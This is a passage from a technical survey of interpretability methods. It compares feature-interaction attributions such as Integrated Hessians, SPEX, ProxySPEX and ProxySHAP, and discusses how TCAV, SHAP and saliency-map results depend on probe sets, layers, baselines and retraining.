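Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend Integrated Gradients to pairs. The Integrated Gradients score of feature *i* is itself a function of the input, so they apply Integrated Gradients to that function. For two different features, this gives

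Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

When *i* and *j* are the same feature, the formula has an extra term, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα dβ. The results form a table with one row and one column per feature, and each row sums to that feature's Integrated Gradients score.

For the product, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both ¼. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals αβ along the path, so Γ₁₁ is also ¼, and by symmetry so is Γ₂₂. For the average, the second derivatives are zero, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are 0, while Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ are both ½.

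The method distinguishes the two models, but its entries are easy to misread. In the product, each feature has an entry of ¼ with itself, although neither feature has any effect alone, and the two entries for the pair add up to ½ rather than 1. In a ReLU network, second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the method needs a smoothed version of the network. The table can also get very large, with more than 14 billion entries for a photograph with 120,000 input numbers.

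### Too many combinations to try

Computing an exact Shapley interaction index for M features requires the model's output for all 2ᴹ sets of features, as does computing an exact Shapley value. Approximate methods need fewer runs of the model, but some still list every candidate interaction, and a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Kang and colleagues note that benchmarks for such methods stopped at about 20 features.

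For longer texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues look for interactions only among the words with the highest Integrated Gradients scores. Using this shortcut, they found that an interaction capturing the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" accounted for 78% of the change in a model's output. But the shortcut can discard features that interact. In the model x₁x₂ − (x₁ + x₂)/2, both features have a score of zero but an interaction of 1.

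SPEX avoids both the full list and the shortcut by assuming that only a few interactions are large, and that each of these involves only a few features. It describes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. A term counts positively when a mask keeps an even number of the features in its set, and negatively when it keeps an odd number. The search for the large terms is similar to decoding a message sent over a noisy line:

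1. Choose masks that sort the terms into a small number of groups, 256 in the main experiments, so that the outputs reveal the sum of each group. Since few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term.
2. Repeat this with shifted masks. Each shift either reverses a term's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which features are in its set. The pattern of signs identifies the set, and an error-correcting code recovers it even if the small terms add noise.
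3. Subtract the terms found so far, which may leave a single large term in other groups, and continue until no more turn up.

Kang and colleagues use three independent groupings. In their main experiments, SPEX ran the model 21,504 times for texts of 12 to 36 features and 43,008 times for texts of 974 to 1,992, so the number of runs only doubled while the maximum length grew more than fiftyfold. SPEX is wasteful for very short inputs, since 11 features have only 2,048 possible masks.

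### How much additive scores miss

Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random masks per text. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The features were words in the film reviews and in DROP, a dataset whose questions involve counting or arithmetic. In HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the features were sentences.

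| Task | Input length | SHAP | LIME | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | −3.94 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | −5.29 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

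The test does not suit SHAP, which scores very poorly on it. Random masks remove about half of the text, while Kernel SHAP gives most weight to masks that remove almost everything or almost nothing. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full text, which is a different goal from predicting the output for random masks. LIME is the fairer comparison, and SPEX outscores it by 0.05 to 0.49.

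For the shortest reviews in the table, a method that lists every interaction of up to three words did as well as SPEX, with an R² of 0.98. SPEX is useful mainly for inputs too long for such a list.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) produced equally accurate explanations with about 90% fewer model runs. They noticed that strong interactions among many features tend to come with interactions among fewer of those features. If three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. In two tasks, when one feature was removed from each of the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the strongest.

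ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to imitate the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. For a text of 256 words, the tests used 4,096 to 16,384 masks. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full set of trees. On average, the explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than additive scores from Lasso. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after Lasso had stopped.

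The trees perform poorly when a large interaction contains no smaller ones. They select one feature at a time, so if five features matter only as a group, no single feature appears useful as the first choice. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations with interactions of exactly five features.

ProxySPEX also reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with ProxySHAP, which relies on the linearity axiom. If v̂ is the trees' imitation of v, then for any interaction score φ that obeys the axiom,

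φ(v) = φ(v̂) + φ(v − v̂).

A new formula gives the first term exactly, and much faster than ProxySPEX's method when the trees are deep. Sampling estimates the second term, which corrects the trees' mistakes. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, previously the best method for small numbers of runs, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best for large numbers. It also handled more than 1,000 features.

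The correction can do more harm than good because its sampling error grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, the number of runs should be far above Mᵏ⁻¹, where *M* is the number of features and *k* is the most features in any one interaction. For triples among 1,000 words, that is far more than a million runs. On the image-and-caption network CLIP, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

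### The case for staying additive

Single scores are easier to read than interactions. To predict the effect of removing "never" from a review, a reader of an additive explanation needs only that word's score, while a reader of an interaction explanation has to find every term that contains "never" and check which of the other words are still in the review. Kang and colleagues accept that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues describe them as harder to parse than single scores.

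Interactions are also hard to check against human judgement. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations list the necessary sentences without recording how they combine. The match therefore shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it described their interaction correctly.

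An explanation that includes interactions can be shorter than one that scores every word. For film reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX used 82 terms on average.

Even if interactions are rare, which is a second argument for ignoring them, a few can decide the output, as the one in "never fails" does. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that the vast majority of interactions are close to zero, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports only 50 to 150 per prompt. The clearest evidence against ignoring them comes from the HotpotQA results for short inputs. LIME's R² was 0.38 and SPEX's was 0.87, so most of what SPEX could predict about the model's behaviour depended on combinations of sentences. For the longest reviews, LIME captured about five sixths of what SPEX did, so an additive explanation may be good enough there.

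When Butler and colleagues allowed only a few masks per feature, plain Lasso often did better than SPEX, which needs many runs before its decoding works. ProxySPEX largely removes Lasso's advantage, beating it even with few masks.

For some purposes, interactions add little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads, components that move information between words, that a model relies on for mathematics. Its additive method searched all 1,024 heads of a Llama model with 300 evaluations and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which used 500 evaluations on only 96 heads. This shows that single scores can be enough to locate important heads, but it is weak evidence of how ProxySPEX performs at its best, because the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 evaluations.

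Butler and colleagues found that using ProxySPEX to choose which attention heads to remove preserved more of a Llama model's accuracy on history questions than using Lasso did. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently, while interactions became more important in later layers. An additive explanation may therefore suit early layers better than later ones.

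SHAP and SPEX led to different repairs in another test. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, answered a modified trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time, although the trolley was heading away from the people and the answer was obvious. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly helped. SPEX found a strong interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would have been a useful control, since those two words alone might account for the improvement.

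Interactions also have a reliability problem. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested how language models react to prompt changes and found that interaction effects were highly unstable even when the output stayed the same. The paper presents this instability as a finding about the models, and supports its method with a theorem that all the interactions together reproduce the output for every mask. But any function can be reproduced this way with enough terms, so the theorem is not evidence that a model reasons through these interactions. The paper's finding that a small number of interactions nearly reproduces the output is better evidence.

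### Stripes multiplied by shape

TCAV has a similar limitation. Suppose a layer represents stripes as *s* and a horse-like shape as *h*, and the zebra logit is s·h. The conceptual sensitivity to stripes is then *h*, which is 1 for a photograph with h = 1 and 0 for a striped shirt with h = 0. Each sensitivity therefore depends on context, which is an advantage over a method that assigns stripes one fixed effect.

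The TCAV score discards this information. If *s* and *h* are positive in every zebra photograph, both concepts score 1. They also score 1 if the logit is *s* + *h*, where stripes raise the logit equally on a horse and on a shirt. As with SHAP, the scores don't distinguish a model that needs both concepts from one that adds them.

An analyst could recover the joint effect by plotting each photograph's sensitivity to stripes against its position along the shape CAV. The points would form a rising line for the product and a flat line for the sum. The photographs would need to include a range of shapes, so zebras alone might not be enough.

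ConceptSHAP, from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, scores concepts as members of a set. It first measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when the later layers receive only the information in a set S of concepts:

η(S) = (accuracy using S − chance accuracy) / (full accuracy − chance accuracy).

To measure accuracy using the concept set S, a small added network reconstructs the layer's activations from the concept scores. Yeh and colleagues call η "completeness", but it measures whether the concepts are sufficient, not whether scores add up. ConceptSHAP computes Shapley values for η(S), so a concept's score is the average change in η when that concept is added, taken over random orderings of the concepts.

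For example, suppose a network perfectly classifies equal numbers of zebras, tigers, horses and lions, and the concepts are "striped" and "horse-shaped". Either concept alone narrows the choice to two animals, so accuracy is 50%, compared with 25% by chance, and η is ⅓. Both together give η = 1. ConceptSHAP gives each concept a score of ½, and these scores again do not show any joint effect.

Applying the interaction formula to η gives 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ + 0 = ⅓, but this doesn't prove that the concepts interact in the class scores. Let *s* be 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones, and let *h* be 1 for horse-shaped animals and −1 for the others. The logits *s* + *h* for zebras, *s* − *h* for tigers, *h* − *s* for horses and −*s* − *h* for lions classify every animal correctly, and none contains an interaction. The ⅓ arises because accuracy depends on which logit is highest, and one concept alone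 leaves two tied for highest.

To measure interaction in a class score, the analyst should use that score as the payoff. The analyst could adapt Schrouff and colleagues' method of subtracting a concept from the activations. This would mean running the later layers with both concepts, without stripes, without the shape, and without either, then putting the four logits into the formula for δᵢⱼ. With many concepts, a method like ProxySPEX could choose which combinations to remove, since it works on anything an analyst can switch off. The result would depend on whether subtracting one concept leaves the others intact, which is doubtful when their CAVs overlap.

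Some researchers study interactions between features that a network has learned, without using human-chosen examples. *SCALAR* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, with only a few active at once, and measures how sparsely features in different layers interact. A new autoencoder design improved this sparsity by about 60% in a toy language model and 39% in GPT-2 Small. Sparser interactions should be easier to trace, but people still have to work out what each feature means.

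### Interaction in the model or correlation in the data

Two features can be correlated in the data without interacting in the model, and some interaction scores don't separate correlation from interaction. Suppose half of the data is (0, 0) and half is (1, 1). The table shows the interaction score at (1, 1) for the two models from the start of this section, with three ways of replacing an absent feature.

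| What replaces an absent feature | Average, (x₁ + x₂)/2 | Product, x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Its value in the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| A random value from the data | 0 | ½ |
| A value from inputs that match the known feature | −½ | −½ |

With matching inputs, knowing either feature reveals the other, so v is 1 when one or both features are known and ½ when neither is. The score is 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½ for both models, because they give the same output on every input that occurs. The average has no interaction, so its score comes entirely from the data.

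*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about the Shapley-Taylor index: with matching inputs, the index can credit features that the function ignores, but with random values from the data it does not. As with single-feature scores, a fixed baseline or random values are therefore better for learning about the model, although they require running it on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0).

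Correlation can also lead a model to learn real interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues explained a random forest, another model made of many decision trees, that predicted house prices. Most of the strongest interactions were between substitutes. When two features both lowered the predicted price, their interaction was usually positive, so together they lowered it by less than the sum of their separate effects. They suspected that correlated features were responsible. But they replaced absent features with fixed averages, and under that rule an additive model has no interactions, however correlated its features are. The forest itself must therefore contain the interactions, perhaps because its trees learned to use either of two features that carry much the same information.

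## How much the answer depends on the analyst's choices

Two analysts can explain the same network with the same method and get different answers, because every method leaves some choices to the analyst. TCAV needs a probe set and a layer, SHAP and Integrated Gradients need a baseline, and LIME needs a rule for altering the input. Some of these choices only add random noise, which shrinks with more data. Others change what the method measures, so two analysts could disagree even with unlimited data.

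### Random pictures

A CAV depends on which random pictures the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV's variance across repeated draws, summed over its entries, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures in each draw.

The result is easiest to see when the CAV is a difference of averages, as in PatternCAV, because the average of N random pictures has a variance proportional to 1/N and the average of the concept pictures stays the same from draw to draw. For CAVs from logistic regression, a linear classifier, the proof assumes that the CAV approaches a limit and that random pictures lie on all sides of the concept pictures' average. In experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, the variance fell at roughly the predicted rate for images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text.

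The proof treats the concept pictures as fixed, although there are usually fewer of them than random pictures. Suppose there are 50 concept pictures and each picture of either kind contributes variance V. With 50 random pictures, the difference between the two averages has variance V/50 + V/50 = 0.04V. With 5,000 random pictures, the variance is about 0.02V, so a hundredfold increase only halves it. To reduce it much further, the analyst needs more concept pictures.

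### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

A steadier CAV gives steadier conceptual sensitivities, whose variance also falls as 1/N. The TCAV score behaves differently because it counts only the signs of these sensitivities. If a photograph's true sensitivity is zero, random error makes the estimate positive in about half of the draws, however small the error is.

All photographs in a class share one CAV, so the signs of their sensitivities can flip together. Suppose 60 of 100 zebra photographs have clearly positive sensitivities and the other 40 have neutral ones whose signs always flip as a group. The TCAV score is then 0.6 in half of the draws of random pictures and 1.0 in the rest, and using more random pictures doesn't change this. If the 40 signs flipped independently, the score would nearly always stay between 0.7 and 0.9.

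In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant while the variance of the CAV fell. They attribute this plateau to photographs whose sensitivity is zero or close to zero, but their argument is partly intuitive. If a sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, its sign does settle with enough random pictures. If its true value is a fiftieth of the error that a single random picture would cause, about 10,000 pictures are needed to bring it two standard errors away from zero. Some of the plateau might therefore disappear with far more than 300 pictures.

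To get a stable CAV, for example to repair a network, they recommend using a difference of averages and as many random pictures as possible. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, because the average score from *s* independent runs has 1/*s* of the variance of the score from one run.

### A smooth curve in place of the sign

Schnoor and colleagues recommend the opposite, a single CAV trained on all the examples. Their α-TCAV replaces each photograph's sign with Φ(αS), where S is the conceptual sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. A sensitivity near zero therefore counts as about ½. The constant α sets the curve's steepness, and a very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score.

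The score for a whole class is the average of Φ(κS/τ) over its photographs, where S is a photograph's sensitivity and τ is the standard error of S, which measures how much S would vary with other probe pictures. With κ = 1, each term estimates the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, so a sensitivity of one standard error counts as 0.84 and two standard errors as 0.98. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over *s* separate runs.

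The table applies their formulas to two photographs, one neutral and one with a true sensitivity two standard errors above zero when a single CAV uses all the pictures.

| Scoring rule | Variance for the neutral photograph | Average score for the positive photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, one CAV | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Sign, average of five CAVs | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Smooth curve, one CAV, κ = ½ | 0.03 | 0.81 |
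| Smooth curve, one CAV, κ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Dividing the pictures among five runs makes the neutral photograph's score much steadier but weakens the evidence about the positive one. Each CAV uses only a fifth of the pictures, so its standard error is √5 times as large and the sign is wrong more often. The smooth curve with κ = ½ has the same average as the five runs and less variance. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance never exceeds that of the average of separate runs, provided the CAV's errors are normally distributed and the analyst knows their covariance.

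With a fixed number of pictures, the smooth curve is therefore the better choice if τ can be estimated well. Averaging separate runs is simpler and shows the variation. Neither method removes the problem entirely, because none of the variances in the table falls as the number of pictures grows. A fixed α would make the neutral photograph settle at ½, but the value of α would be arbitrary.

In tests on bird pictures, smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV from all the pictures partly encodes species, and smoothing cannot correct this. When the researchers compared the scores with a direction that gave each species equal weight, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly as the number of pictures grew, because more data gave a more precise estimate of the direction that partly encodes species.

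### Sampling noise in attribution

LIME is also random, because it switches off parts of the input at random. According to earlier research that Wenkmann and Garreau describe, its scores vary between runs because the linear fit uses too few altered inputs, and with enough of them the scores converge to a fixed limit. That limit still depends on how the analyst divides the input into parts and on how quickly the weight of an altered input falls with its distance from the original. LIME scores are coefficients rather than counts of signs, so they have no counterpart to the plateau in TCAV scores.

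Kernel SHAP has a similar source of noise when it fills in absent features from a random sample of the data, called the background. Caraker and colleagues explained one small neural network, trained on measurements of breast tumours, 20 times with different backgrounds. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and counted a pair as unstable if its order differed in more than 10% of comparisons. Of the 435 pairs, 11% were unstable with 50 background examples and 4% with 200. When they retrained the network 20 times instead, 87% of the pairs were unstable, so sampling noise accounted for a small part of the instability.

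### Layers that disagree

Testing the concept "striped" at two layers amounts to running two different tests. Nicolson and colleagues call a pair of CAVs consistent if adding one to the earlier layer's activations always has the same effect as adding the other to the later layer's activations. This is hard to achieve, as a single ReLU shows. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 does nothing, so no fixed amount added after the ReLU matches both cases.

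They prove that exact consistency is possible only if the layers in between compute a linear function plus a function that repeats with each step along the CAV, which is unlikely in practice. In a ResNet-50, they used gradient descent to search for the later-layer vector that best matched a stripe CAV from an earlier layer, but some error remained. Ordinary stripe CAVs matched worse than the optimised vector but better than random ones.

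Inconsistent CAVs sometimes give contradictory TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues tested this on Elements, their dataset of artificial pictures in which they control each object's colour, shape, texture and position. For the class of solid red squares, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer. The positive influence is hard to defend, since a cross is not evidence of a square. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones.

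To find out how common such conflicts are, they compared each concept's score at every layer with the average score of random CAVs. Their consistency measure is 1 if a concept's score falls on the same side of that average at every layer, and 0 if it is above the average at half the layers and below it at the other half.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency | 0.84 | 0.87 |
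| Concept-class pairs with an even split | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

Most scores agree in direction across layers, but an analyst who tests only one layer cannot tell whether a result is an exception.

### Related concepts and positions

A CAV can also encode more than the concept it is named for, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. The misleading score for "red" described earlier came from a version of Elements in which triangles were the only red shapes. When Nicolson and colleagues made red and triangle always occur together, the two CAVs became almost as similar as repeated CAVs for one concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarities, so a CAV for "red" partly represents "not blue" and "not green".

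A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the probe pictures. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid, so an analyst can split the CAV by grid position and measure the length of each piece. Positions with short pieces contribute little to the conceptual sensitivity. When the probe pictures had stripes only on the left, the long pieces were also on the left.

Deliberately varying the pictures that define a concept can be useful. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, "stripes on the left" scored high, while the score for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from that of random CAVs. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on where they were. An analyst who had unknowingly collected pictures with stripes on the right might have concluded that stripes did not matter.

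### Melanoma scores that looked right

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a medical example. An earlier study of skin-cancer diagnosis had used CAVs at a single layer. Its data were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in a similar public dataset. They tested clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the picture.

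The CAVs for clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures, and 60% to 75% accurate when they were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The TCAV scores looked reassuring with either set, because they mostly agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

The results had agreed across layers and with medical knowledge, but comparing the CAVs with each other revealed a problem. With the expert-labelled negatives, "regular vascular structures" was more similar to "irregular vascular structures" than to any other concept, although the two are opposites. The researchers suspect this was because both CAVs had the same negative examples, and the pattern disappeared when they used random negatives. They concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

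The CAVs for shortcuts were more accurate, at 80% to 90%, but their results were also inconclusive. The ruler CAV scored above random CAVs at one layer and below them at another, although the accuracies at those layers differed by less than one percentage point.

### The probe set

Two probe sets can give different answers even when both are large and carefully labelled. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They used each collection to compute CAVs for the same 32 concepts. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, with an average AUC (the probability of ranking a random picture with the concept above one without it) of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about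 0.08, which is close to perpendicular. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

One likely reason is that the collections show different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's, so the pictures without a given concept also differ. Some of the gap could be sampling noise, which an analyst could measure by comparing CAVs from two halves of the same collection. Two dissimilar CAVs can still give similar TCAV scores, because the score depends only on how each CAV lines up with the gradients.

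Other concept-based methods had the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a sparse linear model that predicted the classifier's output from the concepts labelled in each picture. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. A method that names individual neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

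They recommend probe pictures that resemble the network's training data. The advice is sensible because Pascal may contain few scenes like a hockey arena, but it weakens TCAV's advantage of letting analysts use whatever pictures they can find.

They also question the choice of concepts. One explanation used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door as the concepts for "bathroom", but all five were harder for a classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first recognises a toilet and then infers the bathroom from it. However, they measured difficulty with features from a different network, and several weakly recognised objects could still contribute to a confident prediction. A concept that is hard to learn is therefore worth investigating further, but the network may still use it.

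### Concepts that occur together

More pictures do not separate two concepts that always occur together. *ICON decomposition* (2026) therefore analyses all concepts at once. For every layer, it asks how much of the variance in the activations each concept explains once the others are taken into account:

1. Collect a few hundred pictures with labels for every concept and for the outcome, such as melanoma, and record their activations.
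2. Find the weighted combination of labels and the weighted combination of activations that vary together the most. Subtract this pair and repeat until a new pair adds little.
3. Within each pair, rank the labels by weight. Credit the top label with all the variance it explains, then credit each of the others with whatever it adds.
4. Add up each label's credit, and report the remaining variance as unexplained.

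One experiment used simulated images with known answers, in which some concepts had no effect on the network but were correlated with concepts that did. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while with ICON it grew by at most a fifth.

They then tested a skin-cancer classifier trained on pictures without an artificial microscope border. They added the border only to melanoma test pictures, in varying proportions, so that the border was correlated with the disease. ICON gave the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers at every level of correlation, while the linear probe's figure rose to as much as 12%.

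ICON also identified sex as a shortcut in a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, its accuracy fell from 60% to 53% (guessing gives 50%). This drop is good evidence that the network had used the shortcut, because it does not depend on ICON's assumptions.

The credit rule in step 3 is a convention, and it can exaggerate small differences. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of sex and income, which are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.6, and sex has a very slightly larger weight. ICON gives sex 80% of the credit and income 20%. If income had the slightly larger weight, the shares would be reversed. The rule keeps irrelevant concepts from getting credit, but it can also obscure a real shortcut that is correlated with a stronger concept.

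Unlike TCAV, ICON usefully measures the share of variance in the prediction that the concepts leave unexplained. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and age itself left about 22% unexplained. This remainder could come from a missing concept or from one that the network represents nonlinearly, and ICON does not distinguish them.

### Baselines and disagreeing methods

Attribution has no probe set, but its scores depend similarly on the choice of baseline. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, whatever the network does. A map of a zebra could therefore credit only the white stripes with a black baseline and only the black stripes with a white one. Each map would be correct relative to its baseline, and more photographs would not show which baseline to choose. Averaging over many baselines makes the scores less dependent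 on any single one, but the analyst still has to choose which baselines to include.

Choosing the method is a larger decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared popular attribution methods and found that they often disagreed on the top features, their order or their signs.

Some disagreements between methods are harmless, such as when one measures a slope and the other a contribution. But when two methods both measure contributions from the same baseline and still disagree, as in the earlier example of the smaller of two numbers, it is a sign that the features interact. The analyst should then examine the interaction rather than choose the more convenient answer.

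### Maps from random weights

A map can also look convincing because it depends more on the picture than on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains what the network had learned should then change. Maps from the plain gradient did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, barely changed.

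Later researchers disputed how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result depends on the task. If each picture contains only one object worth highlighting, the maps may look alike for that reason alone. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising from the top leaves the early layers intact for most of the test, so their activations still shape the map. They also noted that a very noisy method can pass easily, because noise varies a lot between networks.

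How the analyst displays the map also matters. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to the black background of a white handwritten digit, whatever the network's weights. A map of absolute values will therefore show the digit's outline even for a network with random weights, although the signs and sizes of the scores inside the outline may be completely different from those of the trained network. Comparing the scores themselves is safer than comparing pictures of them.

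The same paper proposed a second test, which trains the network on shuffled labels. Rahman and colleagues' melanoma experiment, described earlier, was a test of this kind for TCAV. The network trained on shuffled labels still produced large TCAV effects, so concept-based explanations need such controls as much as pixel maps do.

### Correlated features and retraining

Caraker and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, implies that a complete ranking of strongly correlated features cannot be both faithful to each model and the same after retraining. Their experiments show that correlation makes rankings unstable mainly when the features are also about equally important. In the breast-tumour data, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of pairs of retrained models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two other measurements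 with a correlation of 0.82 changed order in only 2% of pairs, because one was clearly more important. In a set of real loan data, none of the three correlated pairs of features had an unstable order.

The researchers explain that in gradient-boosted trees, whichever feature the first tree selects captures most of the signal that the two features share, so later trees gain less from using the other. Their formula predicts that the first feature receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, so the formula overstates the effect.

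Averaging SHAP importance over retrained models reduces reversals, but the low rate given earlier for 25 models came from synthetic data. Perimeter and area still changed order 30% of the time when importance was averaged over 25 models. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was presumably the same.

SHAP may still describe each individual model correctly. A bank that uses one fixed model can report that model's scores, which will not change until it retrains. But treating the ranking as a fact about the world or the bank's policy is a problem. In a simulation of loan applications with correlated income features, the main reason for rejection differed for 43% of rejected applicants depending on which of 25 similar models the researchers used.

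The only thing the proof assumes about input features is that each has an importance score. The same limit therefore applies to a ranking of concepts if retraining can produce one version of a network that relies more on "striped" than on an equally useful correlated concept, and another version that does the reverse.

### What to report

Much of the instability in TCAV comes from defining a concept by examples and from counting the signs of directional derivatives. Feature attribution does neither, but it needs a replacement value for missing features and a way to divide credit among correlated ones. The table shows which of these problems more data can solve and what an analyst could report about each.

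| Choice or condition | Does more data help? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Random pictures for a CAV | Yes for the CAV, but not for the sign of a neutral sensitivity | Number of pictures and runs, spread of the scores, share of inputs within two standard errors of zero |
| Concept pictures | It reduces noise but not bias | Source of the pictures, accuracy on new ones, scores from a second probe set |
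| Layer | No | Scores at every layer tested |
| Correlated concepts | Only if the new data separate them | Similarities between CAVs, results of a joint analysis such as ICON |
| Altered inputs in LIME, background sample in SHAP | Yes | Number of samples, spread over repeated runs |
| Baseline and attribution method | No | The reason for the choice, scores under a reasonable alternative |
| Retraining with correlated features | More models give steadier averages, with ties between interchangeable features | How often the order changes, total importance of each correlated group |

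An analyst who changes one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter, such as a probe set that works well only at late layers. For an important decision, the analyst should choose several reasonable combinations before seeing any scores, run them all, and report the full range of results.

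## What people learn from the explanations, and their use in practice

People can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation even when it is stable and faithful. Researchers have therefore tested both concept-based and feature-attribution explanations on people, usually by asking them what a network relies on or what it will predict next.

### The caption experiment

For their experiment, Kim and colleagues wrote captions inside photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, such as the word "cab" at the bottom. They trained four networks on these pictures, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At a noise level of 30%, for example, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead of the correct one.

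A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had learned to recognise the object. They then computed TCAV scores for an image concept, defined by pictures of the class, and a caption concept, defined by captions with all the other pixels shuffled.

TCAV scores matched this approximate ground truth well. All four networks recognised cabs without captions, and the image concept scored high in all four. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the image concept's score rose with the noise level.

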